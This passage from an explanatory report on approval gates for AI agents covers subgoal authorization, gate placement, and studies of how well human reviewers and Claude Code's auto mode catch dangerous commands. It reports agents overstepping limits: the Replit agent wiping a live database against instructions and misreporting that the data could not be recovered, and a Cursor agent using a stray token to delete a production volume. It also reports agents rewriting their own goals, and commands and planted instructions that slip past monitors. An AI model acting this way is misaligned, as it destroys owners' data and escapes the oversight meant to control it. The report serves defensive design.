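where $\delta_{\text{list}}$ is the chance that the list omits a necessary fact, $\delta_{\text{software}}$ the chance that a bug lets the action bypass the gate, and $\varepsilon_q$ the chance that a checking program wrongly confirms the unsupported fact $q$.

The first term may be the largest. When GPT-5.4 wrote lists for 12 new tools, it included only 46% of the facts that experts considered necessary. After further tests and an expert's review, which took less than a minute per tool, the lists included all of them.

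Even so, the gate comes closer than SeerGuard's world model to the standard for releasing an irreversible action. It had no failures in 140 attempts, so its true miss rate could be as high as about 2.7%. If one proposed action in a hundred were unsafe, at most about one in 3,700 allowed actions would be. The earlier example of a file worth a thousand hours of work required fewer than one in a thousand. This estimate assumes that real unsafe actions resemble the 140 in the test, and an attacker would try to make them different. The gate also works only for facts that a program can confirm, so it can't check whether anyone still needs the logs.

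### When every step is allowed but the plan isn't

A system can check every action properly and still allow a harmful combination. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Runtime Authorization of Self-Generated Subgoals in Long-Horizon Tool-Using AI Agents*, give a small example. An agent is investigating a failed software release. It may select an unreviewed version of the software, record a review, and send customers' traffic to the selected version. It must not send customers to a version that nobody has reviewed. Now compare two runs:

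- The agent selects the unreviewed version, records a review, and sends traffic to it.
- The agent selects the unreviewed version and sends traffic to it.

The last step is the same in both runs, and it is on the list of permitted actions. A gate that checks only the current action must treat the two runs alike, so it either blocks the safe run or allows the unsafe one. Previewing the last step may not help either, because the traffic could switch over smoothly in both.

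In the unsafe run, the agent has changed its own goal. It replaced the original condition for finishing the task with "production responds", which it can meet without a review. Zhu and Wang therefore require authorization for new subgoals as well as for actions. A person or a trusted service first approves a structured contract, which sets out the permitted sequences of actions, the forbidden states, the resources the agent may use and any outstanding duties. If the agent then proposes a subgoal, the software checks that

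$$K_{\text{new}} \subseteq K_{\text{parent}} \cap L_t.$$

Here $K_{\text{new}}$ is the set of action sequences that the subgoal would make possible, $K_{\text{parent}}$ is the set still open under the goal above it, and $L_t$ is the set the contract still permits after the actions $t$ already taken. A subgoal can narrow what the agent may do but never widen it. The software rejects the unsafe subgoal as soon as the agent proposes it, before any traffic moves, and checks each action again just before execution.

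The researchers tested several kinds of check on 48 pairs of workflows. One workflow in each pair stayed within the contract and the other drifted outside it.

| What the check looks at | Drifting workflows stopped in time | Drifting workflows that reached a forbidden state |
|---|---|---|
| Whether each action is on a list | 4 of 48 | 33 of 48 |
| Each action and its stated purpose | 9 of 48 | 33 of 48 |
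| The final state only | 4 of 48 | 33 of 48 |
| All past actions and the remaining plan | 37 of 48 | 0 of 48 |
| The full mechanism | 48 of 48 | 0 of 48 |

Every check let all 48 harmless workflows finish. Most of the improvement comes from considering the history and the rest of the plan, since that alone prevented every forbidden state. The full mechanism caught another 11 workflows. Five of these used resources outside the contract, five relied on an outdated authorization, and one combined subgoals without the required evidence.

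Zhu and Wang, who work at the company Accentrust, constructed these cases themselves, and the 48 pairs are variations on only 25 basic structures. The results therefore show that the checks work as designed, but not how often real agents drift or how much the mechanism would help in practice.

The computation needed to check combinations also grows quickly. If an agent pursues several subgoals at once, the software has to check every order in which their steps could happen. Two subgoals with four steps each can interleave in 70 ways, and three can interleave in 34,650. The researchers' program stops checking at 4,096 and does not issue permission, so the agent would have to fix some of the order in advance.

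Delegation causes a similar problem. Sharma and Shah require that an agent never pass on more authority than it has, which is sensible but not sufficient. In an example from Zhou and Zhang, an agent with permission to buy one item delegates the job to two others and lets each buy one. Neither exceeds its own limit, but together they buy two. To prevent this, the agents need a shared record in which one can reserve the purchase before the other does. Retries need a shared record too, because an agent that repeats a purchase after a timeout may also end up with two items.

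### Fewer approvals without broader ones

If every tool call needed its own evidence, decision record and human approval, agents would be of little use for long tasks. But a general approval of the goal gives the agent too much freedom. According to UT Austin's slides, an approval should cover one exact effect and "never a goal".

These two concerns can be reconciled because one approval can cover many exact effects. In an exercise from the slides, an agent is ready to publish grades for 120 students. A teacher can approve all 120 at once if the approval includes hashes of the class list and the file of scores. If somebody then changes a score, the hash changes and the approval no longer applies. Similarly, an engineer could approve deleting twelve named files in a single decision. The agent might need twelve tool calls to delete them, but it cannot choose which files to delete.

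Zhou and Zhang recommend grouping calls this way when they carry out the same decision, and reusing an approval as long as its conditions hold. The user then needs to step in only when the agent needs more authority or it isn't clear what the user allowed.

An agent often can't list its actions in advance because it has to look around before it can make a plan, so Zhou and Zhang suggest authorizing the work in stages. The user first allows some limited exploration. The agent then looks for an adequate plan that fits within its existing permission, and asks separately for any additional permission.

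The choice of plan matters because different plans need different permissions. In one example, an agent can prepare a report by processing approved records on the user's system or by sending a larger set of data to an outside service. If the agent presents only the second plan, the user may believe the task requires sharing the data. When an agent requests approval, it should therefore tell the user whether a less intrusive plan would work.

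In the shared-folder example, the first stage might let the agent list the files and test deletions in a sandbox. Even this stage needs permission, because copying the invoices into a sandbox could expose them to people who shouldn't see them. The agent could then delete old build outputs under the owner's standing rule and ask the engineer about the logs.

The software can also work out narrower limits from the request itself. *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents* (2026) describes a system that turns a user's request into a temporary policy, which can only reduce the agent's existing permissions. The system hides tools that the request doesn't need and checks the contents of each tool call. If a user asks to change one record, for example, the agent can't change a different one, even though its credentials would allow it. The weak point is again the translation of the request,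 because the policy will be wrong if the system misunderstands the request.

*PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a working system in which AI agents help researchers run scientific workflows. Under the default settings, an agent may read logs and edit files in the user's project directories without asking. It must ask before it writes anywhere else in the user's home directory, because it could otherwise change the file that contains its own permission settings. It must also ask each time it submits a workflow, even if the user has turned off confirmation for routine commands. The developers added these two rules after testing the system. Users can also choose a mode in which the agent only makes suggestions, or one in which it acts without confirmation.

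UT Austin's slides sort actions by their consequences in a similar way. Reading and reversible local edits go ahead automatically, while shared drafts only trigger a notification. Emails, grades and software releases need a person's approval of the exact action. Deleting data needs two people or the emergency route.

Approvals that last for more than one action are also risky because the tool may change. Zhou and Zhang give the example of a tool that starts forwarding data to an outside company while its name and parameters stay the same. Every call would still match the old approval, even though the user never agreed to share the data. A standing permission should therefore also record which version of the tool it covers, and lapse when the tool's behaviour changes.

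## Where approval gates sit between planning and execution

A permission works only if a person or program checks it while the action can still be stopped. A company can put that check in five places. Before planning starts, it can limit what the agent is able to do. It can also have someone review the whole plan, or check each action just before it runs. The database or payment service that would carry out the action can do its own check. Finally, the company can let the action happen but delay when it becomes permanent.

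| Where the gate sits | Information available | What it can still stop | Cost in time and attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits set before planning | The kind of task, but no plan | Anything outside the limits, even if nobody foresaw it | Setup time, and useful work that the limits rule out |
| Review of the whole plan | All the intended steps, with predicted results | The plan or any step in it | One careful reading per task |
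| Check before each action | The exact action and the real results so far | That action and everything after it | A model call or a human decision each time |
| Check at the resource | The exact request, the current data and the caller's credentials, but rarely the purpose | The request, whichever program sent it | Milliseconds for a fixed rule, but engineers must build it into every service |
| Delay before the change is final | The real effects that have appeared so far | Permanent loss, but not disruption in the meantime | Waiting, storage, and someone who notices in time |

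According to *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026), most agent systems in production let a person step in somewhere. The person may approve consequential actions beforehand, review results afterwards, or step in only at warning signs such as sensitive data or low confidence. But a company also needs a way to stop an agent from acting without waiting for that person.

### Whole-plan review at a particle accelerator

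*Osprey* (Hellert, Montenegro and Sulc, 2025) describes an agent system used in the control room of the Advanced Light Source, an X-ray facility in California. The system writes a complete plan before it calls any tool, listing each step and which earlier results it needs, whereas many agents choose one tool call at a time. When plan review is on, the system pauses after planning so that an operator can approve, edit or reject individual steps. It saves its state while it waits, so the operator doesn't have to hurry.

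One test involved the facility's insertion devices, which are rows of magnets, separated by an adjustable gap, that make the electron beam give off X-rays. A user asked Osprey for the smallest and largest gaps over three days, and for a script that would move each device through that range and back while measuring the size of the beam. Osprey had to find the right controls among more than 10,000 channels, look up the past values, write and run the script, and plot the result. An expert would normally need a couple of hours for this.

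An operator who reads the whole plan can see that the range from the archive will determine how far the magnets move, and can correct a wrong device or date before anything happens. An operator shown only a single movement would have much less information to judge it by. Reviewing the plan also takes less attention. The script stopped at 30 points in each direction for about six seconds each, so approving every movement would have required a decision about every six seconds for six minutes per device.

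However, the operator approves the plan before the script exists, because Osprey writes the script during the run using values from the archive. Terraform's plans have the same weakness when they list a value as "known after apply".

Osprey therefore adds other checks to plan review. At the Advanced Light Source, a human must explicitly approve every step that controls the machine, and the software can show the operator the generated code before running it. Fixed operating limits also prevent unauthorized changes, and analyses that only read data run in a separate mode. Hellert and colleagues write that the test needed no operator steering, so the approval presumably covered the whole script rather than each movement.

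Operators can turn on plan review with the chat command `/planning:on` and adjust other approval settings the same way. This is convenient for simple lookups, but plan review helps only when somebody remembers to turn it on. The one successful measurement shows that the arrangement can work, but not how often it prevents mistakes.

Some coding agents have a similar second gate. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes Devin, a coding agent whose users first approve a plan and later review a pull request containing the finished code changes. The second review can catch a bad implementation of a good plan, but it comes too late to prevent anything the agent did to other systems along the way.

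### Checking one action at a time

A check before each action can use the exact request and the real results of earlier steps. *Think Before You Act* (2026) describes an automatic check that examines every "write call", a call that changes something. If the check flags a call, the software discards it, tells the model what is wrong and lets the model try again. After two rejections, the third proposal runs unchecked.

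This adds at most two model calls and prevents a faulty check from stalling the agent forever. But an agent that proposes the same harmful action three times can carry it out, so the check is more like strong advice than a veto. That may be fine for careless mistakes that are easy to fix, but a gate that protects a database should block the action every time.

The main drawback of having people make the decisions is that it takes up their attention. Huang and Zhou (2026), in *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns*, recommend sorting actions with fixed rules first. The software blocks anything on a list of forbidden actions, then allows anything on a list of low-risk ones, and sends only the rest to a person. Checking the forbidden list first keeps a broad rule that allows file changes from overriding a narrow one that protects invoices.

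Tencent's coding agent, CodeBuddy, reduces interruptions by reusing approvals. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's digital regulator, explains that permission to edit files lasts for one session, while permission to run a command can be permanent for a project. If a developer has approved a command that fetches documentation, and a later version also writes an unexpected file, CodeBuddy can ask for approval again, but only if it flags the new command as suspicious.

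### The Replit deletion and the code freeze

An instruction in a prompt is the weakest kind of gate, because it works only if the agent follows it. The Replit agent that wiped a live database in July 2025 had explicit instructions not to proceed without human approval, according to Fortune (2025). SaaStr, the company whose data the agent deleted, also counted eleven warnings in capital letters. No software enforced these instructions, and SaaStr writes that Replit offered no way to enforce a code freeze.

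The agent had direct access to the live database throughout. SaaStr hadn't realised that the preview version of its app used the same database as the live one. Any change to data in the preview therefore changed the real data, much as Salesforce's live preview mode executes real actions.

The lasting damage was smaller than the first reports suggested. The agent reported destroying "months of work", but the project was nine days old and the data was recoverable. Fortune reports that Jason Lemkin, SaaStr's founder, restored it manually. In IT Brew's *How reversible is an agentic mistake?*, a Replit spokesperson said that saved checkpoints had reversed the mistake. The Stack, a technology news site, called the affair largely a social media storm and criticised Lemkin for believing the agent's report that the data could not be recovered.

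That criticism seems fair about the data, but it doesn't excuse the failed code freeze. If the agent had ignored the same instructions and emailed 1,200 executives, no checkpoint could have recalled the emails.

Replit's main remedy was to separate the databases. According to its documentation, the agent's sessions now connect to a development database, while the published app uses a different one. This limit is set before planning and works even if the agent ignores every instruction. Replit also announced a planning-only mode, in which users can discuss changes without the agent making any. SaaStr doubts that this mode would enforce a code freeze.

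### The PocketOS deletion

Nine months later, on 24 April 2026, another agent deleted a live database. It belonged to PocketOS, which makes software that car-rental firms use to manage bookings. The company's founder, Crane, describes the incident in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*. The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. During routine work in the staging environment, which is meant for testing, it ran into a credential mismatch and decided to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosts PocketOS's systems.

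The agent searched for an access token, found one in an unrelated file, and used a single request to delete the volume containing the production database. The deletion took nine seconds, and Railway's API didn't require confirmation. The agent had instructions not to run destructive commands unless the user requested them, so a prompt had again failed to prevent an unapproved action.

Railway's own account confirms that nothing at the resource stopped the request. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab writes for Railway that volumes deleted through the website's dashboard stayed recoverable for 48 hours, while the API deleted them immediately. Software agents could therefore use the API to bypass the gate Railway had built for people using the dashboard. Railway already knew about the difference, which an employee had explained in the support thread *Postgress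 volume lost* (2026) to a customer who had deleted a volume on 13 April.

Crane and Railway initially gave very different accounts of the backups. Crane wrote that the newest recoverable backup was three months old, and that customers were arriving to collect cars whose bookings had vanished. Railway later recovered the data, which Crane and Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, both say took 30 minutes once they were in contact (Leib, 2026, *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*). The 30 minutes must exclude the earlier wait, since Crane still had no answer more than 30 hours after the deletion. Abdelwahab adds that Railway keeps separate disaster backups off site, but that the deletion had made the backups look unavailable.

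Crane and Abdelwahab also disagree about the token. Crane complains that Railway's tokens can't be restricted and that every one is "effectively root", meaning it can do anything. Abdelwahab replies that customers could already limit a token to one workspace, project or environment, but concedes that Railway hadn't made this option obvious. These claims are partly compatible, because the limits Abdelwahab describes for ordinary tokens restrict where a token can act, while Crane also wanted to restrict what it can do. PocketOS had created this token only to manage web domains. If those domains belonged to the live service, a token limited to the production environment might still have been able to delete the production volume.

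### What a preview would have changed

The agent later wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. A model's later explanation isn't reliable evidence of why it acted, but a good preview could have corrected that mistake. For example, a dry run could have returned the volume's name, its environment and the services that used it.

Other previews might well have missed the problem. Deleting a volume in an isolated copy of the staging environment would have harmed nothing that mattered. A world model with the same information as the agent might have produced the same guess. The agent added the deletion only after it got stuck, so reviewing the plan at the start would have helped only if the software also blocked steps outside the approved plan.

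Even an accurate dry run would have been only advisory, since the API would have accepted the deletion request without one. A token that could only manage domains would have stopped the deletion without anyone having to predict its effects, and so would a confirmation that the agent couldn't complete by itself. Crane suggests a text message, an email or typing the volume's name. The first two could work if the agent can't read the messages, but an agent can easily type a name.

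The confirmation request would still have needed a preview, because someone asked only whether to delete "volume 3d2c42fb" might well have said yes.

A preview matters less in the Replit case because a code freeze forbids every change, however harmless its predicted effects. A dry run might have shown that the agent was about to delete 1,206 executive records, but a read-only credential would have blocked the deletion without anyone having to review the plan.

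### Delaying the point of no return

After the PocketOS incident, Railway (2026) extended the 48-hour delay to deletions made through the API. Abdelwahab explains that, by default, the software sets a later deletion time instead of deleting the volume at once. Railway also emails the customer a link to restore the volume.

A delay has an advantage over every preview because it gives people time to see what really breaks. But this only helps if the failure appears before the delay ends. The car-rental firms noticed their missing bookings at once, but in the shared-folder example, a script that reads the logs once a quarter has only about a 2% chance of running in any 48-hour period, so the delay would almost certainly end before anyone noticed the failure.

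Delays can also get in the way of ordinary work. In *Volume stuck in deletion grace period blocking new deployments*, a customer couldn't reinstall a service because the old volume still counted towards a storage limit and the customer had no self-service way to delete it sooner. In *Detached volumes can't be deleted*, another customer, meirelon, saw a deleted volume still listed, concluded the command had failed, and kept repeating it. An agent could make the same mistake and then try something more drastic. The service should probably answer each deletion request with the date the data will disappear.

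Companies can also hold back new data. IT Brew describes a cleaning company whose agent processes job records and could overwrite good ones. A second agent now puts new records in a temporary store and notifies an employee, who can undo a mistake. This takes more of the employee's time than an automatic delay, but it doesn't rely on something breaking first.

### A rule for placing the gate

An approval gate is useful only if it comes once the information needed to judge the action is available and before the harm becomes permanent. The accuracy of the preview determines how early that information is available. If the preview shows everything that matters, a person can approve the whole plan before it runs. If it doesn't, the gate should be closer to the action, where the software can check the current state. When some of the information appears only after the action, no earlier approval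 can use it, so the company running the agent has to delay the final effect, limit the possible damage in advance, or bar the agent from taking that action.

Whether an extra gate is worth its cost depends on the size of the harm. As in the earlier calculation, $q$ is the chance of harm despite a good preview and $L$ the average loss from a harmful action. Let $c$ be the share of harmful actions that the gate would stop, and $G$ the gate's average cost per action in time and attention. The expected loss is $qL$ without the gate and $(1-c)qL$ with it, so the gate is worthwhile when

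$$c\,q\,L > G.$$

The loss $L$ depends on whether someone can undo the action. Suppose that someone notices and reverses a harmful action with probability $u$, at cost $R$, and that the company otherwise suffers the full harm $H$. Then

$$L = uR + (1-u)H.$$

A more accurate preview lowers $q$ and better backups raise $u$, so either can remove the need to review each action, but neither replaces permission. In the formula, a single loss of a million dollars counts as no worse than a thousand losses of a thousand dollars, so a company that couldn't survive the single loss should also set an absolute limit.

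### Editing a draft

Suppose 5% of an agent's edits to a draft are bad, the author always notices, and undoing an edit takes a minute. The author then spends an average of three seconds per edit undoing bad ones. If approving an edit takes 30 seconds, requiring approval isn't worthwhile, even if the author would catch every mistake at that stage.

The agent should therefore edit freely in a document that keeps its earlier versions, and the author can read the finished result. The approval gate belongs at publication. If a website automatically publishes every saved version, the agent should work on a separate copy.

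### Changing a production database

Deleting a production database is at the other extreme. The earlier figures were a thousand hours' work and a preview that misses a harmful deletion one time in 200. Without a way to undo the deletion, the expected loss is five hours. A ten-minute review that stops 80% of harmful deletions saves four hours on average, so it is worthwhile.

If a 48-hour delay is added, and someone notices 95% of harmful deletions in time and restores the data in an hour, the expected loss falls to about 15 minutes. The review then saves about 12 minutes, barely more than it takes. If people notice 99% of them, the review saves less than three minutes and is no longer worth doing. These numbers are invented, but they show how much depends on whether anyone notices. A delay may be enough for a directory that people use every day, but it isn't enough for records that someone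 reads once a quarter.

An agent should normally prepare a database change on a close copy of the live system, using a credential that works only on that copy. In an interview with Latent Space, Cooper argues that ordinary staging environments always drift from production, and recommends testing on fresh copies of the live services, with personal data altered. Such a test can show how many records a change affects, but not how customers or other companies' systems will react.

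A person should then approve the exact change, and the database should check its conditions again before applying it. Adding a delay helps with deletions, but less with a wrong price, because customers may place orders before anyone corrects it. The approval gate therefore has to come before the new price goes live.

### Sending a payment

A payment preview can show the amount, the fee and the recipient exactly, but it may not show that the invoice is fraudulent. IT Brew quotes Devvret Rishi, an executive at the data company Rubrik, warning that bank transfers and actions outside a company's own systems are hard to undo. For such actions, $u$ in the formula is close to zero.

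Suppose that one payment in a thousand is wrong despite a good preview, that a reviewer would catch 80% of the wrong ones, and that a review costs two dollars of the reviewer's time. Reviewing a payment is worthwhile if the amount is above

$$\frac{2}{0.8 \times 0.001} = 2{,}500 \text{ dollars.}$$

Smaller payments could go through under a standing rule. The rule would also need a limit on the total, because an agent could otherwise split one large payment into many small ones, perhaps without meaning to avoid the review.

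IMDA describes how Terminal 3, a data privacy company, sets such a limit for an agent that runs its payroll. Each month, before the agent starts planning, the human resources director issues a credential that lists the employee records the agent may use, the rules for expenses, and a maximum total transfer equal to base salaries plus a margin. During execution, separate secure hardware checks every action against the credential and blocks anything outside it. An error within the limits could still get through, so a company should also check the recipients and amounts before it sends the money. If the bank allows scheduled payments, the company can make a final check before the payment date.

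### Official guidance on which actions need approval

IMDA's May 2026 framework similarly recommends human approval before high-stakes actions, such as editing sensitive data or making a final medical or legal decision, and before irreversible ones, such as permanently deleting data, sending messages or making payments. Unusual behaviour should also trigger a review, for example when an agent picks a delivery route twice as long as the median. Users can add their own conditions, such as approval for purchases above a certain amount.

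Under the framework, the reviewer of a complex plan may also need to edit it instead of just accepting or rejecting it, as Osprey's operators can. If no human supervisor is reachable, the system should refuse the action by default, though that is a poor choice in some emergencies. An agent may bypass or "forget" an instruction in a prompt, so IMDA also advises companies to enforce approvals through the system wherever possible, and both database deletions support that advice.

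One of the framework's case studies nearly follows the placement rule. Dayos, a company that automates office software, rated each type of internal IT request by how bad a mistake would be, whether someone could undo it, and whether human review was realistic. About 60% of requests, such as password resets, go ahead without an engineer, though the user confirms the agent's proposal and a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks. For another 30%, the agent proposes a fix and an engineer approves it. The agent doesn't handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes and releases to production.

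Neither Dayos's questions nor IMDA's list of risk factors includes the accuracy of the preview, which seems like a real omission. Deleting twelve named files may be as irreversible as running a script that chooses which files to delete. But a reviewer can judge the first from a list, while the script may choose different files when it runs than it did in the preview.

How an agent should handle email depends on whether sending it counts as reversible. IMDA classes sending messages as irreversible. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a technical guide for developers, puts email in a middle category, where the agent acts, notifies the user and lets them undo the action. That works only if the mail program holds each message for a while before sending it, because the sender usually can't recall a message once it has left.

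The two sources also interpret frequent approval differently. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* suggests that if users always approve a type of action, developers should consider letting it run automatically. IMDA warns that when people rarely reject or change anything, they may have stopped reading the requests. Either interpretation could be right, so before a company removes the gate, it should find out whether its reviewers would notice a bad request.

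## What human and automated reviewers catch

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a large test of whether reviewers notice planted bad requests. Claude Code is a coding agent that asks for permission before it runs most commands. In auto mode, a language model checks the commands instead and blocks those it judges dangerous.

A research vendor hired 1,053 testers for a coding study. The testers knew that someone was evaluating them, but not what the vendor was measuring. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved it, but nothing dangerous ran even if they did.

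Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%). Anthropic also published how often the two disagreed, so this table can be filled in from those figures and the totals.

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

Having a tester review whatever auto mode let through would have raised the number of commands caught from 937 to 943. If testers' mistakes were unrelated to auto mode's, they should have caught about 16 of the 116 commands it missed, but they caught six. The commands that auto mode missed were apparently harder for people to catch too.

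Testers also refused fewer dangerous commands as sessions went on, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. Fatigue is the obvious explanation, but part of the drop may come from a change in who was answering, because people who click quickly reach their fiftieth prompt sooner.

A detection rate this low makes review worthwhile only for larger payments. In the earlier example, a two-dollar review that caught 80% of wrong payments was worthwhile for payments above 2,500 dollars. If it caught 13.6%, the threshold would be about 14,700 dollars.

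The testers weren't working on their own code, though, and had no real project at risk. Someone in a test environment might reasonably assume that a destructive command can't hurt anything, while a developer at work would probably check more carefully. Anthropic was also evaluating its own product and used the results to justify making auto mode the default.

The comparison covers only dangerous commands, so a reviewer who refused everything would have scored 100%. Auto mode doesn't appear to refuse everything. In an earlier test described in Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, it blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 real tool calls from the company's employees.

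### What the automated reviewer misses

In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) accepts that auto mode is better than constant confirmation requests, but points out that 11% of the dangerous commands still got through. Willison would also like more independent confirmation.

Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested auto mode by inserting synthetic attacks into recorded coding sessions. It shared some of the successful attacks with Anthropic, which then strengthened auto mode. The miss rate fell from 12% to 7% across the shared attacks and a set that Anthropic never saw. Anthropic warns against reading 7% as the miss rate in ordinary use, because Apollo designed the attacks to find weaknesses.

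The earlier version of auto mode missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what an employee wanted. With so few cases, the true rate could be anywhere from about 8% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the software identified the danger but misclassified the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a set of proposed code changes) hasn't agreed to a force-push, which can overwrite a project's shared history. More accurate forecasts of an action's effects wouldn't fix these mistakes about permission, but asking the user might.

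Auto mode reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't influence what it approves. It doesn't read the tools' replies either, which protects it from planted instructions but also leaves out useful facts. If an agent tries to cancel "job abc123", auto mode can't check whether the agent looked that name up or invented it. Anthropic has since given auto mode some information about the current state, such as which files have unsaved changes before a command that could discard them.

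Some commands show almost nothing about what they will do. Willison imagines instructions that tell an agent to download model files with a particular package before running a project's tests. The package is malicious and steals the user's data, but the command looks like routine preparation. Willison doesn't see how any version of auto mode could stop it.

Two of Anthropic's other results are weaker evidence than they look. None of 720 attempts to hijack its newest models with planted instructions succeeded in auto mode, but only 0.09% succeeded without it, so auto mode had almost nothing to catch. Among real sessions flagged by a safety system, 6.3% of sessions with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. But users chose the mode themselves, and may well have kept manual approval for riskier work.

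Results in *SEAM* (2026) suggest that one language model can catch what another proposes partly because it has a different role. When asked to judge 450 harmful tasks, GLM-5.3-Flash answered "stop" on 405. When it acted as the agent, it went ahead with the harmful step in 164 of those 405. This fits the earlier suggestion that agents often propose actions they could have recognised as harmful.

How far auto mode can be trusted with irreversible actions depends on how often agents propose harmful ones. If one in a hundred proposed actions were unsafe, auto mode would catch 89% of the unsafe ones, and about one in 900 of the actions it released would be unsafe. About one in 115 of the actions the testers approved would be unsafe. The thousand-hour file required fewer than one in a thousand.

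Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. That advice seems inconsistent with a 13.6% detection rate, unless such a review is very different from clicking through prompts. Reducing the number of prompts wouldn't be enough, since testers missed about 83% of the dangerous commands even early in a session. Reviewers probably also need something better to read than a command.

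### Why people reject more plans than commands

Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents but only 3% of its requests for permission to take a single action. One likely reason is that plans are easier to judge. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem*, plans and diffs (line-by-line comparisons of a file before and after a change) give reviewers the most information, while most approval prompts in real products show one raw command. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but runs whatever code is in the script. Users also see plans less often, and usually before the work has started, when changing direction takes little work.

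The figures suggest that people pay more attention to plans, but they don't show that people are better at finding the faults in them. Suppose a share $b$ of proposals are bad, and a reviewer rejects a share $d$ of the bad ones and $f$ of the good ones. The overall rejection rate is

$$bd + (1-b)f.$$

If 3% of commands and 39% of plans were bad, a perfect reviewer would produce Anthropic's figures while detecting bad commands and bad plans equally well. Someone who rejected plans only out of personal taste could also produce the 39%.

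Users' reasons for rejecting a plan may have little to do with danger. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. When asked why they step in, 65% said the agent had misunderstood the task or gone in the wrong direction, and 54% said its approach was wrong or too complicated. Only 34% mentioned a risky or destructive command.

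Developers who review an agent's code carefully don't necessarily review its actions carefully. Of those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of an agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without looking closely, compared with 67% of other developers, which isn't a significant difference. Developers who read diffs did report approving four types of action less casually, including destructive commands and changes to production settings. These are self-reports, and cautious people may simply be more likely to read diffs.

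### Plausible plans and misplaced trust

Measuring how well reviewers catch faults requires plans with known faults. In *Plan-Then-Execute*, He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025) gave 248 online participants six everyday tasks and an assistant based on GPT-3.5, an early language model. The assistant wrote a plan for each task, then carried it out in a simulation. Three of the original plans were correct and three had faults. Some participants could edit the plan, some could check and correct each action, some could do both, and some could do neither.

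The researchers asked participants whether they trusted each plan to give a correct outcome. They counted an answer as right if someone trusted a fully correct plan or distrusted a faulty one. The ranges below span the four groups.

| Task | Original plan | Right answers about the plan | Success with no human involvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency | Faulty | 11–27% | 0% |
| Pay a credit card bill | Faulty | 11–21% | 78% |
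| Book a TV repair | Faulty | 3–10% | 44% |
| Change some alarms | Correct | 80–97% | 95% |
| Book flights | Correct | 82–90% | 98% |
| Plan a trip to Japan | Correct | 75–85% | 6% |

On average, participants were right about half the time, whether or not they could edit the plans. Someone who trusted all six original plans without reading them would have done equally well.

The credit card result makes people look worse at judging plans than they were. That plan counted as faulty but worked 78% of the time, so trusting it wasn't foolish. The currency plan is much better evidence. It put two transactions into one step, but the assistant could take only one action per step, a rule participants had learned in a tutorial. The plan never worked unless someone changed it, yet 80–89% of the participants who couldn't edit it trusted it. He and colleagues suggest that the plans' clear, logical structure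 made them look trustworthy.

Editing the plans raised success on the currency task from zero to 10–13%, but it also damaged some good plans, and success on the alarm task fell from 89–95% to 75–82%. Reading the plan couldn't have prevented the failures on the Japan trip task, because the plan was correct and the assistant usually picked an unsuitable itinerary while carrying it out. When participants could check each action, success on that task rose from 3–6% to 22–23%.

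Newer agents write much better plans than GPT-3.5 did. Those plans should have fewer faults, but the remaining ones may be harder to see.

### Showing reviewers more

Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of adding information to an approval screen in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*. In one of their scenarios, a user allows an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. A planted instruction leads the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a file called `report.csv`, and the agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The tool, recipient and file name all look fine.

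Eighty volunteers, 20 for each of four screens, made 12 decisions each. Half of the requests were unsafe.

| What the screen shows | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| The user's original instruction and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
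| The same facts, organised around the combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from adding information. The last change, which only reorganised the information, may also have helped, but the adjusted estimate ranges from about 20 points fewer unsafe approvals to 4 points more. It made no difference to violations that depended on several linked steps, where people approved 7 of 30 with either screen.

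Even with the poorest screen, these volunteers refused 45% of the unsafe requests, about three times the rate in Anthropic's study. They had good reason to be suspicious, because they made only a dozen decisions and half of the requests were unsafe. In a job where nearly every request is harmless, the best screen would probably do much worse than it did here. A hundred approvals would also take 55 minutes with the best screen, compared with 27 with the simplest, so detailed review makes sense only for a small number of important actions.

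A more helpful display can also make people too confident. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), people judged an agent's finished answers, not its plans. In one study, participants often accepted a wrong answer because the agent's process seemed "reasonable". The researchers then built a screen that listed the agent's assumptions and the task's requirements, with a tick beside each requirement the agent had met.

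In a small study, twelve people checked an agent's work using a display that put a green tick beside each requirement the agent reported meeting. They made 37 correct judgements out of 48, compared with 35 out of 48 using the ordinary record of the agent's steps, and they found errors somewhat faster. But when they accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7, compared with 3.6 using the ordinary record. A plausible cause is that the ticks followed the agent's own account, so a requirement it wrongly reported as met still got a tick. A preview that repeats an agent's claims in a tidier form could mislead an approver in the same way.

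### What a preview needs to show

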